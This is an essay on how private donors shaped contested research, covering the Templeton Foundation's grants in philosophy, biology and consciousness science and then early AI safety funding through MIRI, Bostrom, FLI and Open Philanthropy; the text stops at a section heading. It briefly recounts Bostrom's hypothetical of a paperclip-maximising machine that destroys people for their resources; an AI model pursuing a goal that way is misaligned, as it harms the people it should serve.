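The foundation denied a front-page Wall Street Journal story that it supported intelligent design, and even Woit, a critic, accepted the denial in *Templeton on ID*. In 2007 a foundation official wrote to the Los Angeles Times that the science behind the intelligent-design movement was not sound. By 2011 the foundation was telling intelligent-design researchers on its website not to apply. It also paid for a programme against creationism at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and for BioLogos, an organisation that promotes evolution to Christians.

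Cryonicists never made a comparable concession to cryobiologists, since they kept freezing people. But the break did not win over the foundation's firmest opponents. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, a recent study of a later Templeton project in biology, finds that many researchers are still suspicious.

### The Royal Society

In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held a lecture series with Templeton money. Sunny Bains, a science journalist who taught at Imperial College London, cited the lectures in *Thin end of generous wedge* (2005) and complained that such links made the foundation look like part of the scientific establishment. She pointed out that reporters would ask questions if a "McDonald's Foundation" paid for research on fast food, yet none had asked about the religious aims behind the new Oxford centre.

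In 2007 the Royal Society considered taking Templeton money for another programme. Eleven fellows, five of them Nobel laureates, lobbied successfully against it. One was Harold Kroto, who had shared the 1996 chemistry prize with Smalley, the critic of molecular nanotechnology. *Royal Society's stance on religion under fire* (2008) names the cancer researcher Paul Nurse among the fellows who complained about the society's links with the foundation.

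The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, another prominent opponent, told *Nature* in 2011 that faith is a virtue in religion and a vice in science. He thought the foundation wanted to make religion respectable by associating it with scientists. His objection is boundary work in Gieryn's sense. Better research could not answer it, because people like Coyne and Kroto would object to the association even if every grant produced excellent science.

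Other scientists set different limits on working with the foundation. The society's president, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, continued to work with it as an individual, and Richard Dawkins called him a "Quisling" for doing so, according to HuffPost's *A Scientific Defense of the Templeton Foundation*. A *Nature* editorial after Templeton's death in 2008 called total opposition to the foundation unwarranted, but warned scientific organisations against accepting so much money that they might appear to be swayed by religious considerations. Cobb and Coyne (2008) wrote to the journal that the editorial perplexed them.

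### Bains's charges

Project Reason, an organisation that promotes secularism, then hired Bains to investigate the foundation. Coyne and Kroto were on its advisory board, so her investigation was no more independent than a history Templeton had paid for. *So you think you knew Templeton?* (Coyne, 2011) reproduces her five charges. She accused the foundation of disguising an unchanged religious agenda, of cronyism, of filling its "Big Questions" advertisements with its own advisers and grantees, of paying for other organisations' events without telling the participants, and of links to groups that opposed mainstream science on subjects such as climate change.

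The evidence for cronyism was that more than half of the previous dozen prizewinners had been connected with the foundation before they won, and that board members did well at getting grants and speaking engagements. The physicist Paul Davies won the prize in 1995, later wrote a list of suggested research topics for one of Templeton's books, and was a trustee by 2010.

Bains published her paper in the journal *Evolutionary Psychology*, and the journal's blogger criticised it in *About the Templeton Foundation*. He wrote that a private organisation could give its prize to whomever it liked. He had also seen reviewers at US government research agencies favour their friends, which he thought worse because the money was public. He noted that Bains gave no source for one of her more serious claims, that the foundation's reports listed people who had unknowingly taken part in its events.

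He was right that a donor may honour its friends, and in a small field the foundation would struggle to find a suitable winner it had never met. But this makes the prize poor evidence that anyone else values the work. In his comparison with public agencies, he also overlooked that a scholar of science and religion who fell out with Templeton's advisers had no comparable funder to turn to.

Assessing the political charge against the foundation depends partly on separating its spending from that of its president, Templeton's son Jack. Jack spent his own money on conservative causes, including more than $1 million to support California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage. The foundation itself gave more than $1 million to the conservative Heritage Foundation between 2005 and 2008. These sums were small by the foundation's standards, but they gave secular academics another reason to keep away.

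### Wiebe and religious studies

Donald Wiebe, a scholar of religion, wanted his discipline to explain religious belief scientifically and avoid theology. In *Religious Biases in Funding Religious Studies Research?* (2009), he argued that Templeton's grants put "subtle pressures" on researchers to tailor their work to the foundation's religious aims, or at least to present it as serving those aims.

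Wiebe's main case was a Templeton project at Queen's University, Belfast. Some junior researchers there had doubts about the funding, and he obtained the proposal. The applicants set out to show that religious belief had given people an evolutionary advantage, which is an ordinary scientific hypothesis. But they also suggested that "the hand of God at work in the mind of man" might have influenced the evolution of cooperation, and assured the foundation that the project fitted its mandate. Wiebe could not tell whether they meant this or had written a clever pitch for money.

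Either reading supports Wiebe's claim about pressure on the language of proposals. Neither shows that the money altered any results, since he does not compare the proposal with what the researchers later published. Applicants to public agencies also flatter their funders. Wiebe's other case was an Oxford project on why people believe in God, which had a £1.9 million grant. Kroto also attacked that project, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, while the researchers defended it as a legitimate study of how natural religious belief is.

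The warnings Wiebe received are more troubling than the wording of the proposal. People told him "in no uncertain terms" not to air his concerns publicly, because he might endanger the discipline's future funding. He does not suggest that the foundation had any part in this. Scholars with few other sources of money apparently protected their funder without being asked.

### "No coercion, no corruption"

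Many grantees rejected the idea that the foundation interfered. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, neither of them religious, said the money came without conditions, or in Haidt's words, "No coercion, no corruption." *Nature on Templeton* (Coyne, 2011) quotes at length from a *Nature* article in which others gave similar accounts. Michael Shermer, who edits a magazine that debunks pseudoscience, said the foundation had never hinted at an ideological slant. John Cacioppo, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had just published survey data linking religious affiliation with worse health among African-Americans when he began a Templeton project in 2007. He expected a protest, but the foundation put his result on the front page of its website.

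The foundation pointed to its careful peer review and to the leading institutions it worked with. Michael Murray, a vice-president, said the goal was scientifically informed theology and philosophy, and science that was "conceptually rigorous and clear". Good reviewers can keep out bad proposals, but they only see what people submit, and the foundation had already decided to spend millions on forgiveness research. Grantees can also be sincere when they say they are free, even if people whose questions suit the foundation less never apply. Jeffrey Schloss, one of the trustees, admitted that without the foundation there would be "a bit less accommodationist fluff", meaning work that tries to integrate science and religion at the expense of rigour.

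Some grantees also found that appearing independent mattered more than being independent. The philosopher Michael Ruse had accepted Templeton money and did not think doing so was dishonourable. But he was relieved that none of it had funded his latest book, because critics would have called him a paid spokesman.

### The Foundational Questions Institute

Physicists found a partial way around this problem. Between 2006 and 2009 the foundation gave $8.8 million to Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to set up the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi). The institute funds leading scientists' work on basic problems about time, space and the origin of the universe. At its conferences, which Tegmark called "a coming-out-of-the-closet experience", physicists could discuss questions that many had stopped raising in public.

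Sean Carroll, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, was one of the foundation's more outspoken critics. He thought doing science meant accepting a purely material explanation of the universe, and he disliked the foundation's interest in the spiritual. He would still work on scientific projects it funded, such as FQXi, as long as they did not appear solely under its name. This let him do the physics without lending his reputation directly to the foundation's other causes.

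This kind of regranting protects scientists only if they know who is paying. Bains had complained about events whose participants did not know, and an intermediary can make the original funder harder to identify. The institute still depended on Templeton's money and worked on questions he wanted answered. Templeton had little reason to demand any mention of religion, since he believed that whatever physicists learned about the origin of the universe would be a discovery about God.

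## Templeton money in philosophy, biology and consciousness research, 2010–2026

After John Templeton's death in 2008, his main foundation came to emphasize psychology, philosophy and physics more than theology. By 2020 it was giving away more than $100 million a year, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Science and Religion Have Never Been More at Odds* (2020). Templeton's money had largely built the field of science and religion, but philosophers, biologists and neuroscientists already had their own departments, journals and long-running debates, and most of them could work without his funding.

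### Philosophy's largest funder

The John Templeton Foundation is the largest single funder of philosophical projects in the United States. It gave philosophers roughly $57 million in the five years to 2016, while the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, gave them roughly $7 million. These figures come from *Future of Templeton Philosophy Funding Uncertain*, an article on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site that has carried advertisements for Templeton projects. The site's editor compiled the figures for a conference session and calls them a rough estimate. The article doesn't explain which projects count as philosophy, and large Templeton grants often pay for scientists too. But even if only half of the $57 million went to philosophy, Templeton gave about four times as much as the endowment.

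Philosophers need this money less than one might expect from the figures. Universities pay most of them to teach, and they can write papers without a laboratory. Grants pay for junior posts, conferences, work with scientists and time away from teaching. A dominant donor therefore influences which topics get extra attention more than whether anyone can do philosophy.

Philosophers disagreed about whether to accept Templeton money. In *Thoughts on Templeton Foundation Funding?* (2010), Brian Leiter wrote on his blog, Leiter Reports, that the foundation had confused some intellectual issues but had funded substantial philosophical research "without unsavory strings attached". Jason Stanley, then at Rutgers University, vowed in 2013 never to take its money or appear at conferences it funded. He expected its funding to produce a huge number of papers written from a religious perspective, and said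 people respond to their funders' agendas without realising it. Butterflies and Wheels' *Because of Templeton* quotes the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who supported Stanley and thought the foundation's real aim was to make sure that religion "keeps a seat at the table".

### Mele, Dennett and free will

The best-known Templeton project in philosophy was about free will. Alfred Mele of Florida State University directed it, and a $4.4 million grant funded four years of work from 2010. About fifty scientists, philosophers and theologians took part, as Mele (2023) recalls in *Free Will*. Most of the money went to scientific studies, according to the blog Fixing Psychology (2012). The project also included theological work on divine freedom and what a supreme being might mean for human freedom.

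Some neuroscientists had announced that free will was an illusion. They relied partly on experiments that Benjamin Libet began in the 1980s, in which people's brains seemed to make a decision before the people were aware of it. Mele objected that the subjects were making trivial choices, such as whether to flick a wrist, which he compared to taking one of many identical jars of peanuts from a supermarket shelf. An unconscious bias may settle a choice like that, but it doesn't follow that people make important decisions that way.

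In *Are we free?* (Prospect, 2014), the philosopher Daniel Dennett praised Mele's book *Free* and agreed with its argument. He also asked readers to imagine a sound scientific report in favour of eating fat, paid for by a "Foundation for the Advancement of Bacon". He argued that the research might be honest and excellent, but readers should remember that its message was the one the funder had hoped for. Dennett acknowledged that Mele had disclosed the Templeton grant prominently, but still advised scientists not to get too close to the foundation.

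Mele published a response, and the chronology supports him. He had already argued in a 2009 book, a year before the project began, that the experiments did not show that people make all their decisions unconsciously. His work did not always suit religious believers either. In one survey he asked 90 students about a man who keeps a stranger's $20 in a world where everything is physical and decisions are brain processes. In that case, 73% said the man had free will, compared with 21% when a drug and a computer chip had forced his decision. Mele concluded that most people don't think free will requires a soul.

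In *Templeton "dialogue" about free will* (2014), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Coyne made a better objection than Dennett's. He thought the foundation picked people whose record suggested they would reach conclusions it would like, though he did not accuse Mele of bending results. A grantee's honesty doesn't answer this objection, but being chosen for an opinion doesn't make the opinion wrong. Dennett, who had stopped taking Templeton's money years earlier, checked Mele's reasoning and found it sound.

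*Surrounding Free Will*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of the project's main books, calls the result fascinating, but the reviewer discloses having received Templeton funding. The foundation kept funding the subject after the dispute, announcing $5.3 million in 2019 for philosophers and neuroscientists to study free will (Coyne, *Templeton wastes more than $12 million*, 2019).

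### The Cambridge conditions

In 2023, Dennett sent Daily Nous a longer account of his dealings with the foundation. He wrote that the foundation had been a major funder of Cambridge University's 2009 celebration of Charles Darwin's bicentenary, and had required the organisers to hold several workshops on Darwin and religion. In one, a theologian spoke on "evolutionary Christology" and explained how God had arranged for evolution to produce a species worthy of him. Dennett had also attended Templeton workshops elsewhere that had to include theologians, and he remembered the theologians sitting in embarrassment until their turn to speak.

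If Dennett remembered correctly, the foundation interfered directly in the programme of an academic meeting, which no one alleged about Mele's project. One philosopher, who had helped organise a Darwin celebration at Toronto, thought Cambridge should have refused the money. Toronto had paid for its event with funds from the university and a Canadian public research council, and a university as rich as Cambridge could certainly have turned the foundation down. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with the conditions, because the foundation was only interested in how science and religion relate, and thought the organisers should have found better speakers if the theology talks were poor.

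Dennett stopped taking Templeton money after this. Around 2014, at the Santa Fe Institute, he asked a representative of the foundation whether it could split in two, with one part for neglected science and the other for religion and wellbeing. The representative said this would be legally trivial but that the foundation did not want to do it. Dennett concluded that the foundation wanted the science to lend prestige to its work on spirituality. He compared it to an heiress who fills a museum with great art so she can hang her boyfriend's paintings among the masterpieces. He had included the comparison in his review of Mele, but Prospect deleted it.

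One Daily Nous reader pointed out that the comparison assumes religion is the talentless boyfriend. Dennett's complaint would still apply if the boyfriend were gifted, because any painter should earn his reputation with his own pictures.

### The end of the philosophy department

In 2023 the foundation closed its Philosophy and Theology department. A new department called Religion, Science, and Society took over its work and that of two others. An unnamed source told Daily Nous that the director and administrative staff had lost their jobs, leaving nobody with experience of philosophy grants. The foundation's spokesman, Benjamin Carlson, denied that this experience had been lost. He said existing grants were safe and that the foundation would continue to fund philosophy across all its departments, especially when philosophers worked with people from other disciplines.

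The reaction showed how much philosophers had come to depend on a few employees of one foundation. One reader worried that, without a philosopher to judge proposals, the foundation would fund projects that were "intellectually bankrupt" but impressed non-specialists. A long-standing grantee, writing anonymously, instead expected the remaining staff to reject philosophy because they could not tell good proposals from bad. Either outcome would be less likely at a public agency that sends proposals to panels of specialists, since the panels remain when an official leaves.

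Some philosophers have found support in the foundation's other programmes, such as its research on purpose in living things, which examines whether biologists can usefully explain organisms in terms of goals. According to another of Coyne's posts, *The John Templeton Foundation is at it again* (2024), one grant for research on agency and purpose was worth $14.5 million and ran for three years until August 2024. Such funding suits philosophers of biology but doesn't help someone who works alone on metaphysics. Carlson said the foundation had never set a budget for any single discipline, so outsiders can't easily tell whether philosophy as a whole has received less since 2023.

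### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Since the 1930s, most biologists have explained adaptation mainly by natural selection acting on random genetic mutations. Supporters of an extended evolutionary synthesis think this neglects the part organisms play in their own evolution. An animal's body develops differently in different conditions. Animals change their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams, and this can affect which traits help their descendants survive. Besides genes, offspring also inherit some of their mother's microbes and the habits they learn from others.

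In 2016 the Templeton foundation gave £5.7 million (about $8 million) to a team led by Kevin Laland of St Andrews and Tobias Uller of Lund, according to the University of St Andrews' *International project to further our understanding of evolution* (2016). The University of Southampton reported that the universities and institutes involved added £2 million. *Science* magazine put the grant at $8.7 million and reported that the foundation approached Laland after noticing a debate about the synthesis in *Nature*, and asked him what it would take to resolve it. Michael Murray, the foundation's vice-president, told the magazine that this was a chance "to show there is something there or to move on to other things".

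The team made 12 predictions and tested them in 22 projects. Chiu and Laland (2021), in *Putting the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis to the Test*, give the grantees' own account of the results. Four of the predictions show what was at stake:

| Subject | Traditional expectation | The team's prediction | What the team reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes first | Genes change, and then bodies do | Bodies can change first, in response to the environment | In many plants and animals, evolved differences resemble their ancestors' flexible responses |
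| New variation | Unbiased | Systematically biased, often towards useful forms | The way butterflies develop limits how their eyespots evolve, though some groups escape the limit |
| How useful traits spread | Through selection | Also through learning, culture and other non-genetic inheritance | Dung beetles need microbes from their mothers to grow and digest food properly |
| Surroundings that organisms have altered | No different from other surroundings | Systematically different | The two kinds have different properties and lead to different evolutionary responses |

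Most of these results are compatible with both views. The predictions often use words like "can", "may" and "sometimes", and a single good example is enough to show that something can happen. Biologists mainly disagree about how often it happens and how much it matters. Chiu and Laland do not report that any of the 12 predictions failed. The prayer trial that Templeton funded in the 1990s was a stricter test, because the researchers had predicted specific complication rates.

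### Whether the money gave it undue prominence

The synthesis had only a small place in the literature before the grant. ProSocial World (2016), a sympathetic outlet, reported that only 12 articles and books had named it in their titles between 2008 and 2016, and correctly expected more to follow. By the end of the project, 92 researchers had produced more than 200 publications and given more than 260 talks. Coyne noted in *Once again* (2016) that the grant funded 10 of the 26 presenters at one evolution conference, and that someone from the foundation was in the audience.

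Coyne set out his objections in *Science magazine's piece on the Giant Templeton Evolution Grant, and my response* (2016). He thought the synthesis combined old ideas with reasonable ones that nobody had shown to be important, and that the foundation was pulling evolutionary biology towards its own goals. He estimated that the grant might equal 10% of annual spending on the field by the National Science Foundation, its main US public funder, but the grant covered three years, so the annual figure was closer to 5%. One of his readers pointed out that Templeton would have spent the money on its own interests anyway, so other evolutionary biologists had not lost it.

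Other scientists besides Coyne were sceptical. Hopi Hoekstra of Harvard thought the supporters of a new evolutionary synthesis had very little data. The biochemist Larry Moran called Templeton money tainted in *Templeton gives $8 million to prove that there's more to evolution* (Sandwalk, 2016). He also thought the supporters were attacking a 1960s version of evolutionary theory and ignoring what biologists had since learned about random genetic change. Greg Wray of Duke saw no need for a new synthesis either, but he welcomed the grant as a chance for the supporters to prove him wrong.

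The team sometimes invited critics of the synthesis, as it did for a 2017 workshop that also included philosophers as independent arbiters. But Coyne complained in *Here we go again a Templeton sponsored evolution conference about hot topics* (2018) that he found no critics on the programme of the project's main conference.

The team published in leading general journals, including *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. This is good evidence that other biologists valued the individual findings, but not that they accepted the synthesis. The *Science* paper, for example, showed that beetle horns evolved from structures related to wings, and a biologist can accept that without wanting a new theory of evolution.

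Supporters and critics still disagree about whether biologists need a new framework. The John Templeton Foundation acknowledges in an article that critics of the synthesis often call its ideas unnecessary, even if they are right. The project's own philosophers concluded that nobody can describe the traditional view simply, and that the two sides disagree about history and what counts as an explanation, as well as about data. The argument has also become personal. The biologist John Welch speculated about the "extra-scientific motives" of evolutionary theory's critics, and a supporter replied in *Who's afraid of the Extended Synthesis?*, published by Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, that Welch seemed to be trying to enforce conformity. More experiments by the same team are unlikely to end this dispute.

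### Rival theories of consciousness

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a sister organisation, took a different approach to theories of consciousness by funding adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean. This partly answers Coyne's complaint about picking congenial scholars, because the foundation funded researchers whose theories conflicted with one another.

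The first of these collaborations to produce results compared two prominent theories. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole with more influence over itself than the parts have separately. Tononi expects the back of the brain to matter most. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene champions, holds that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

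The Cogitate Consortium, a team that belonged to neither camp, ran the experiment and published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

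| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas, but the prefrontal cortex lacked some details |
| How long does activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back matched the picture's duration, and there was generally no second burst |
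| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Some frontal and visual areas did, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory made an important prediction that failed. Tononi thinks connections within the back of the brain determine what a person experiences, but the synchrony his theory predicted there was missing. Dehaene expected the brain to broadcast the picture's disappearance as well, but there was no second burst of activity. Neither camp gave up its theory, but both now had recorded failures that they had agreed beforehand would count against them. The evolution project produced no comparable record of failed predictions.

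The consortium had announced early results in June 2023, and some news reports suggested that integrated information theory was ahead. That September, 124 researchers, including Dennett, signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims, and that journalists were presenting it as a leading theory without good reason. They also worried about how the theory might affect ethical questions about coma patients, fetuses and lab-grown brain tissue.

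Other researchers thought the letter went much too far. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the theory had many problems, compared the word "pseudoscience" to a nuclear bomb dropped on a regional dispute. In March 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a new version of the critics' case, along with a reply from Tononi and his colleagues. In the same issue Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged both sides to stop using such labels.

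The letter is a clear case of boundary work, aimed mainly at Tononi's theory rather than his funder. The critics had a point about the experiment, because measuring how long a patch of cortex stays active can't test the theory's claims about which physical systems are conscious. But the experiment did test predictions about the brain that Tononi was willing to stake the theory on, and one of them failed. Proponents of a pseudoscience usually risk less than that. Even under fair rules, the donor still influences which theories get tested, and a place in a well-publicised contest can make a theory look important before anyone has seen the results.

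### Whether the critics changed Templeton

Dennett told Daily Nous that the foundation had adjusted its policies in response to people like him, and that his friends who now took its money with a clear conscience might show some gratitude. The anonymous grantee disagreed, saying that nobody inside the foundation paid any attention to Dennett. The grantee credited the improvement between 2010 and 2020 to Murray, his colleague Kimon Sargent and the well-trained staff they hired.

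Both had an interest in their version, and Dennett did not explain which policies had changed. Outside pressure probably mattered over intelligent design, which the foundation publicly disowned after bad publicity. The evidence that it mattered for the later changes is much weaker. The foundation rejected Dennett's one specific request, to separate its science from its work on religion. However, Murray and Sargent were trying to attract good academics, who had heard the criticisms, so the critics may have influenced them even if nobody at the foundation paid attention to Dennett.

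The foundation's standing has improved most among researchers who judge it one project at a time. Teams at Cambridge, Stanford and St Andrews joined the evolution project. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had accused the foundation of essentially buying credibility (Pigliucci (2011)), and Religion News Service names him among those who refused its money. Yet he is on the project's list of affiliated researchers and wrote a chapter for its book. He was willing to appear alongside people the foundation paid, though this doesn't show that he was paid himself.

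The Templeton Religion Trust approached Anjan Chatterjee, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, about a grant to study how art affects understanding. He accepted $240,000 and told Philadelphia Magazine that the funder had placed no constraints on him. He said that people worried about Templeton skewing research should find more funders for the same work. Coyne has remained critical, arguing in December 2024 that "purpose" and "agency" were the foundation's new names for God.

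## AI safety on private money, 2000–2022

Templeton's later grants mostly went to people who already had university posts in philosophy, biology or neuroscience. Research on the dangers of very powerful AI, by contrast, began in 2000 in a small charity outside the universities. For most of the next two decades it depended on money from a few people who had made fortunes in technology and from smaller donors with the same worries.

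### MIRI and the machine-learning academics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that helped define the alignment problem, which is how to make sure a highly capable AI system acts in accordance with human values. For years the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to win over influential thinkers and helped run the Singularity Summit, a conference. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to technical work, mostly mathematical theory about reliable reasoning. One question it studied was what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that would take too long to check.

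MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less. It held fundraisers in summer and winter, and a single donor could make a large difference. Blake Borgeson, for example, gave $300,000 (MIRI, 2016), roughly a sixth of a year's income.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) seldom published in peer-reviewed venues. When a funder asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, MIRI sent five, mostly by newer staff. One had appeared in the proceedings of a computer science conference. Two were papers MIRI had posted online, one was an unfinished draft, and nobody had yet written up the fifth.

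David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reported Krueger's findings in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article critical of the field.

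Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Many alignment researchers discussed their work on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosted posts on transhumanism and on what imaginary AIs might decide. Krueger wrote there that some established researchers thought its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which people know little but feel certain.

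Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving, believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. Cryobiologists had avoided cryonicists for a similar reason. Open Philanthropy's criticism of MIRI is unlikely to be exaggerated, because it was published in an explanation of why Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI money, and MIRI's staff read the text beforehand.

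### Bostrom at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the same concern into a university. In a 2003 paper he popularised the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine may destroy people without any hostility towards them if it needs their resources to make more paperclips. Bostrom later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much cleverer than humans might arise and what could go wrong.

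The book reached people whom MIRI's technical papers did not. *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, credits it with a big influence on Elon Musk and others in technology. The book also joined a reading list for newcomers to the field, along with books by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

Bostrom's position at Oxford made it harder to dismiss the subject as an amateur's hobby, but machine-learning researchers had no particular reason to defer to a philosopher. They needed to hear the argument from someone in their own field. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was the most prominent researcher in the field to take up the subject.

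### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run charity, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk, who was already an adviser to a Cambridge centre on existential risk (CSER, 2015), then gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

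FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. It received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015). In July it announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who would share about $7 million, or about 7% of the amount requested.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran its grant procedure much like a public agency's. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants for most projects first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words and, if FLI approved it, a proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a set of answers for applicants, FLI said that the first-round reviewers were mostly professors, whose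 names it kept secret. Applicants did not need academic credentials. FLI also promised to refuse ordinary AI projects that researchers had repackaged to suit the theme, a problem familiar to critics of Templeton's grants.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and his colleague Anthony Aguirre had founded the physics funder FQxI in 2006, at first with Templeton money, as FQxI's *About Us* partly recounts. FLI and FQxI used the same kind of expert review. Both also paid grants through a donor-advised fund (an account from which a charity makes grants on someone else's advice) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as FQxI's *Zenith Grants* confirms for the physics programme. FLI therefore distributed Musk's money to computer scientists in much the same way that FQxI had distributed Templeton's to physicists.

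The winners included both AI safety insiders and established academics. Bostrom received the largest award, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy, about a fifth of the total. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also lists Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers; Manuela Veloso, one of his predecessors; and Francesca Rossi, who headed the field's main international conference body. Dietterich planned to study how an AI system can notice when it faces a situation it wasn't prepared for.

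Scientists of that rank had plenty of other work, so their willingness to join a programme on AI safety was an early but limited sign of acceptance. Dietterich's subject interested many people who gave no thought to superintelligence, and FLI had deliberately defined its theme broadly enough to include that subject, along with labour markets, legal liability and autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's $6 million because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Its account of the programme is favourable but describes several problems. Before asking for a commitment, FLI implied that there were more very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy's staff later found. Universities could take no more than 15% of a grant for overheads, and some applicants did not know whether they had to negotiate this with their institutions. FLI also told finalists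 that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds.

Open Philanthropy suspected that deep learning was underrepresented among the winners partly because the budgets were small. All of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The first large attempt to bring mainstream academics into AI safety therefore attracted many eminent people but relatively few who worked on the technology that later made the subject urgent.

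### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

Open Philanthropy got its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made risks from AI a priority in March 2015 and soon became the field's most important institutional donor. Its staff had known MIRI's for years, and it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned a review of research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, split up the four results MIRI had written up, so that two advisers reviewed each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the results. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

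Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper on computer programs that can prove things about systems like themselves. The advisers thought the results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to extremely powerful AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress.

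This prediction protected MIRI from the verdict, and no outsider could check it. But very few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. He had collaborated with MIRI, which was one reason Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the finished papers without the reviewers' names, so other researchers could read criticism that a journal would normally have kept private.

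Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have let it grow as fast as possible. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research, but wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention to alignment early and inspiring other researchers. It also valued having a group that was more pessimistic than everyone else. Staff thought they could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would best signal their attitude. Because the field had few referees, the size of a grant had come to serve partly as a public assessment of the recipient's work.

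Open Philanthropy changed its mind within about a year and gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The main reason was an enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. MIRI had not yet written up this result in 2016, and none of that year's outside reviewers had seen it. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical.

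Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's annual grant partly because of one respected outsider's opinion. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it shows how few people's judgement mattered. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers rated poorly could not turn to another large donor with different advisers.

### Learning from earlier fields

Luke Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow as part of Open Philanthropy's research on the history of philanthropy. MIRI had previously published his interview with Frickel about intellectual movements. The cases in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) included bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism, animal advocacy, cryonics and nanotechnology. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and calls for proposals, and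 that these often worked. He also found that fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

Muehlhauser doubted that every success could be copied. Free-market economists had benefited from decades of funding, but large companies and their owners stood to gain from the economists' ideas. Campaigners against factory farming had no such backers and had grown through many small donors. AI safety differed from both because it relied on a few very rich people with no obvious financial interest in its conclusions.

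His study appeared in April 2017, after Open Philanthropy had supported FLI's call for proposals and made its first grant to MIRI, so it justified methods already in use more than it helped choose them. Much of what Open Philanthropy had just criticised in MIRI matched his warning about the early publicity and scornful tone of cryonics and nanotechnology advocates.

### Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown

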